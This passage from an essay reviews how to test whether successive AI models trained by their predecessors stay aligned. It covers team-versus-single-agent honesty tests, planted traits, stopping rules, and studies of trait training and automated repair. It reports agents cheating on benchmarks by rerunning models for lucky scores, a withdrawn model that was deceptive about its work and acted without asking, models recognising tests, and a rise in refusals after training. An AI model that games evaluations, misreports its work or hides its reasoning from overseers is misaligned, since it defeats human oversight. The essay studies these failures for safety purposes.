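Testing premise (2) requires giving the same contracts to a single copy of A[4], to the lawyer alone, to a group of copies without her, and to the whole team. Graders score each review's quality and honesty separately, without knowing who wrote it. A single overall score could hide the problem Shen and colleagues found, where teams of agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics.

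The samples have to be fairly large. If single copies conceal a known risk in 2% of reviews and the team does so in 5%, the reviewer needs about 590 contracts for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the team fails without the lawyer but does well with her, its safety depends on her part in the work, and the engineers shouldn't reduce that part to save time.

### Planting a harmless trait

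Filtering the training data can't rule out hidden inheritance of traits, because subliminal learning passes them through data that look unrelated. The reviewer can measure this transfer directly by planting a known trait.

Suppose engineers give the copies of A[4] a fondness for lighthouses. The copies do their usual work for the lawyer, the usual filters remove any mention of lighthouses, and the engineers train a student on the resulting reviews as usual. They also train a control student on reviews from the same team without the planted trait. Testers then ask all the models a set of open questions. If the altered copies mention lighthouses in 60% of their answers, their student in 14% and the control student in 2%, then about a fifth of the trait passed to the student, since (14 − 2) / (60 − 2) is about 0.21.

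The reviewer should plant more than one trait, because Egan and colleagues found that some traits pass to a student much more readily than others. He should also plant a useful habit, such as a rare kind of warning, to see whether the student keeps it. The model that grades the reviews should have planted traits too, since it can influence the student without writing any of the data.

If he doesn't tell the company's auditors what he planted, the exercise tests them too. But even if he planted ten traits and they found all ten, he could be 95% confident only that they find at least 74% of traits like these.

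Engineers can also roughly estimate a, the factor by which each round multiplies an inherited fault, by running several more rounds without planting the trait again. If a is 0.2, less than 1% of the trait remains after three rounds, but if a is greater than 1, the loop is amplifying the trait.

The test is limited because a planted trait such as a fondness for lighthouses never earns a better grade, whereas flattering the lawyer might. Flattery could therefore spread through a pipeline even if every planted trait fades.

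### Testing on unfamiliar inputs

A student also has to keep the property on inputs unlike its training set. Chen and colleagues held back tests that differed from the agents' targets in one of three ways: new scenarios of the same kind, a new subject, or a new format. For A[5], these might be supply contracts from an unfamiliar industry, a property lease, and a negotiation by email instead of a written review. The reviewer should report the three results separately, because success on the first is weak evidence of success on the last.

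Somebody still had to think of these situations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations. The tests should therefore include a period of limited, closely watched real work before A[5] trains anything.

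None of this tests premise (5). The reviewer could go back to the company a year later, give it all the relevant facts and ask whether it is glad it followed the advice. That would uncover regret, but if the advice had changed the company's values, the company might have no regrets.

### Deciding in advance what would stop the process

Before seeing any results, the reviewer writes down which result on each test would stop the process, how many attempts the engineers get and who has the power to stop it. Limiting the attempts matters because results vary by chance. If a faulty model has a 20% chance of passing a test, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that their agents proposed, and in 26 of these the agent had run the same model again, hoping for a luckier score.

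A test without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose A[5] reviews 3,000 independent contracts without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%. At that rate, a system called a million times could fail about 1,000 times. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million calls would take about three million trials without a failure.

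Even the 0.1% limit depends on conditions that real tests often violate. If the 3,000 contracts are 30 rewordings each of 100 originals, they may provide little more evidence than 100 trials, for which the limit is about 3%. Chen and colleagues sensibly count the underlying scenarios rather than the rewordings when deciding whether a benchmark is large enough. But their safety benchmarks have around 200 examples on average, so even a perfect score would leave a limit of about 1.5%. If the graders recognise only half of all failures, the limit doubles. The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test, and to a model that behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

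Stopping has to mean more than cancelling a release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model was more deceptive about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking. The decision shows that a comparison between generations can lead a developer to hold back a finished model. But the company hoped to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. That may be reasonable if the fault came from the later training, but a reviewer would want evidence that it did. In the lawyer's pipeline, a failed A[5] must not write examples, grade reviews or advise her until engineers have found the cause.

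### Comparing each round with the original

The reviewer repeats the tests after every round and compares the results with those of the previous model and of the first model he accepted as having the property. He starts from an accepted model because an assistant that answers at random isn't a useful standard for honesty.

The capability check in the study by Chen and colleagues shows why the original matters. They rejected a training method if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities, but with their sample sizes the check usually missed drops smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The instruction-following score fell under all ten methods they reported, by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them, and all ten passed the check.

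This was a single round. If a pipeline lost 10 points per round and compared each model only with its predecessor, it could lose 40 points in four rounds without detecting the loss. A comparison with the original model would probably detect the loss after two rounds, when it reached 20 points. An honesty test of the same size would have the same weakness.

For a fair comparison, the reviewer has to keep the original model, a set of questions and the grading model unchanged, because a new grader might give higher marks to the same behaviour. The reviewer also needs fresh questions in every round, since old ones can leak into training data, and should test the original model on them too.

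Anthropic's recommendations also suggest using an older model to search automatically for inputs where a weaker model would fail to predict a stronger model's behaviour. Anthropic knew of no work on this when it published them. The outside lawyers could use such a search to decide which of A[5]'s reviews to read first. It would work less well in later rounds, when the original might fail to predict nearly everything A[5] does.

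### OpenAI's study of beneficial traits

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published some evidence of this kind. Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations improves it in others. They wrote descriptions of fifteen traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. They trained a baseline model from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation, on only the standard data.

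The trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that weren't part of its training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a stricter test, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model only on conversations about health and measured its behaviour in other areas. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations. For example, on impossible coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

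Part of the change was extra caution. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when the researchers counted only questions both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 evaluations that drew on real users' conversations, so some of the headline figure may not carry over to ordinary use.

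The study bears mainly on premise (3), because it tests whether a trained disposition extends to unfamiliar inputs. It doesn't test whether a student inherits an aligned teacher's disposition. One control experiment also makes premise (1) more important. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model didn't improve significantly. The benefit came from what the judge rewarded, so a judge with poor standards might spread bad behaviour just as widely.

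For premise (4), Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour survives pressure. Instructing the models to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. They also trained models on bad medical advice, which lowered the trained model's score on an evaluation of general misalignment by 0.08 points and the comparison model's by 0.36.

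That second comparison is weaker than it looks because the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that any long period of reinforcement learning might have made the model's behaviour harder to change. One attack is also not equivalent to fifty ordinary rounds. The results are self-reported, and many of the evaluations are internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't fully repeat them. The study doesn't address premise (2).

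### Anthropic's study of automated repair

Chen and colleagues tested something closer to a round, in which one model improves another. They chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and cheating on rewards, and a small open model that showed each one. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing methods, training the small model for about half an hour per attempt and sharing their results.

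The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method got zero if it failed to improve any one of them. The agents weren't allowed to train the small model on their own answers or those of any stronger model. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't generalise.

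The most relevant experiment used a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable but had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 was allowed only to create training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

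This is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can help align its successor. But the 65% is the best of more than 50 results on the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve scores on, so it probably overstates the repair. In the small-model experiments, the researchers had kept that audit as an independent test. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result doesn't show how large the gap between generations could safely be.

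The evidence concerns one step of premise (3), and it is about repair rather than inheritance, because the rules stopped the agents from passing on their own dispositions. It also depends on failures that a benchmark can measure, whereas iterated amplification is meant for work that nobody can score. The study doesn't test premise (2), because the agents worked in teams but the researchers didn't check whether a team was more likely to cheat than one agent. The study doesn't test premise (4) either, because they didn't check whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

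These results are also self-reported, and Claude models did much of the grading. Anthropic has released the software that runs the agents, which lets outsiders repeat the small-model experiments but not the one on the early Opus 4.8.

### Safety cases for training runs

A reviewer would normally assemble such evidence into a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have structured safety documentation earlier, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This earlier timing suits an inductive argument, because A[5] can affect A[6] long before anyone releases either of them. However, OpenAI describes full safety cases as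 an aspiration and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation.

Several of OpenAI's proposals would help the reviewer. Someone who did not help write the safety case would write a dissenting report on its possible flaws, as 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Each senior leader who reviews the case could veto the run, auditors would have enough access to check the case's claims, and training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI also recommends thresholds that block a run if models recognise too often that they are being tested.

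The same article reports that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. If the inspections in premise (3*) reveal a harmful plan in A[5]'s reasoning, the safer response is to stop and look for the cause, because penalising the reasoning might only remove the evidence.

The guidelines describe a process but contain no results, so they don't yet support any of the premises. A run could also pass for reasons unrelated to alignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and that it depends heavily on isolating its models during training. Isolation can stop a misaligned A[5] from attacking anyone, but it doesn't stop A[5] from writing slanted examples for A[6]. An inductive safety case therefore needs separate evidence about alignment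 and a record of each model's later uses.

That evidence may become harder to collect. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets more difficult as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. This counts against premises (3*) and (4), since every successful round produces a more capable model for the overseer to inspect. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their training on traits didn't make a model harder to monitor than the baseline. But they compared models from the same starting point, so their result doesn't show what happens as capability grows over many rounds.

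### Evidence available and missing

| Premise | Available evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The overseer and first assistant have the property | Experiments on how well people judge and resist AI advice, mostly with laypeople; the finding by Jagadeesh and colleagues that results depend on what the judge rewards | Error rates for the actual overseer, measured before each round against a sufficiently persuasive model |
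| 2. Amplification keeps it | Comparisons by Shen and colleagues and by Srinivasan and colleagues, in which teams often behaved worse than single agents | The same comparison with a human overseer in charge and assistants that have each passed their own tests |
| 3. Distillation keeps it | Bounds on average copying error; experiments on lost and inherited traits; gains on unfamiliar tests reported by Jagadeesh and colleagues and Chen and colleagues | Planted-trait results from a production pipeline; an inspection that reliably finds harmful aims |
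| 4. Losses stay small over the rounds | Small training loops that drifted; one test of persistence under harmful training; one repair of a slightly stronger model | Many complete rounds with an overseer, each compared with the original model |
| 5. The property is good enough at the end | Better scores on health and mental-health evaluations, which measure short-term benefit | Long-term studies of whether people who rely on such systems keep values and decisions they would endorse |
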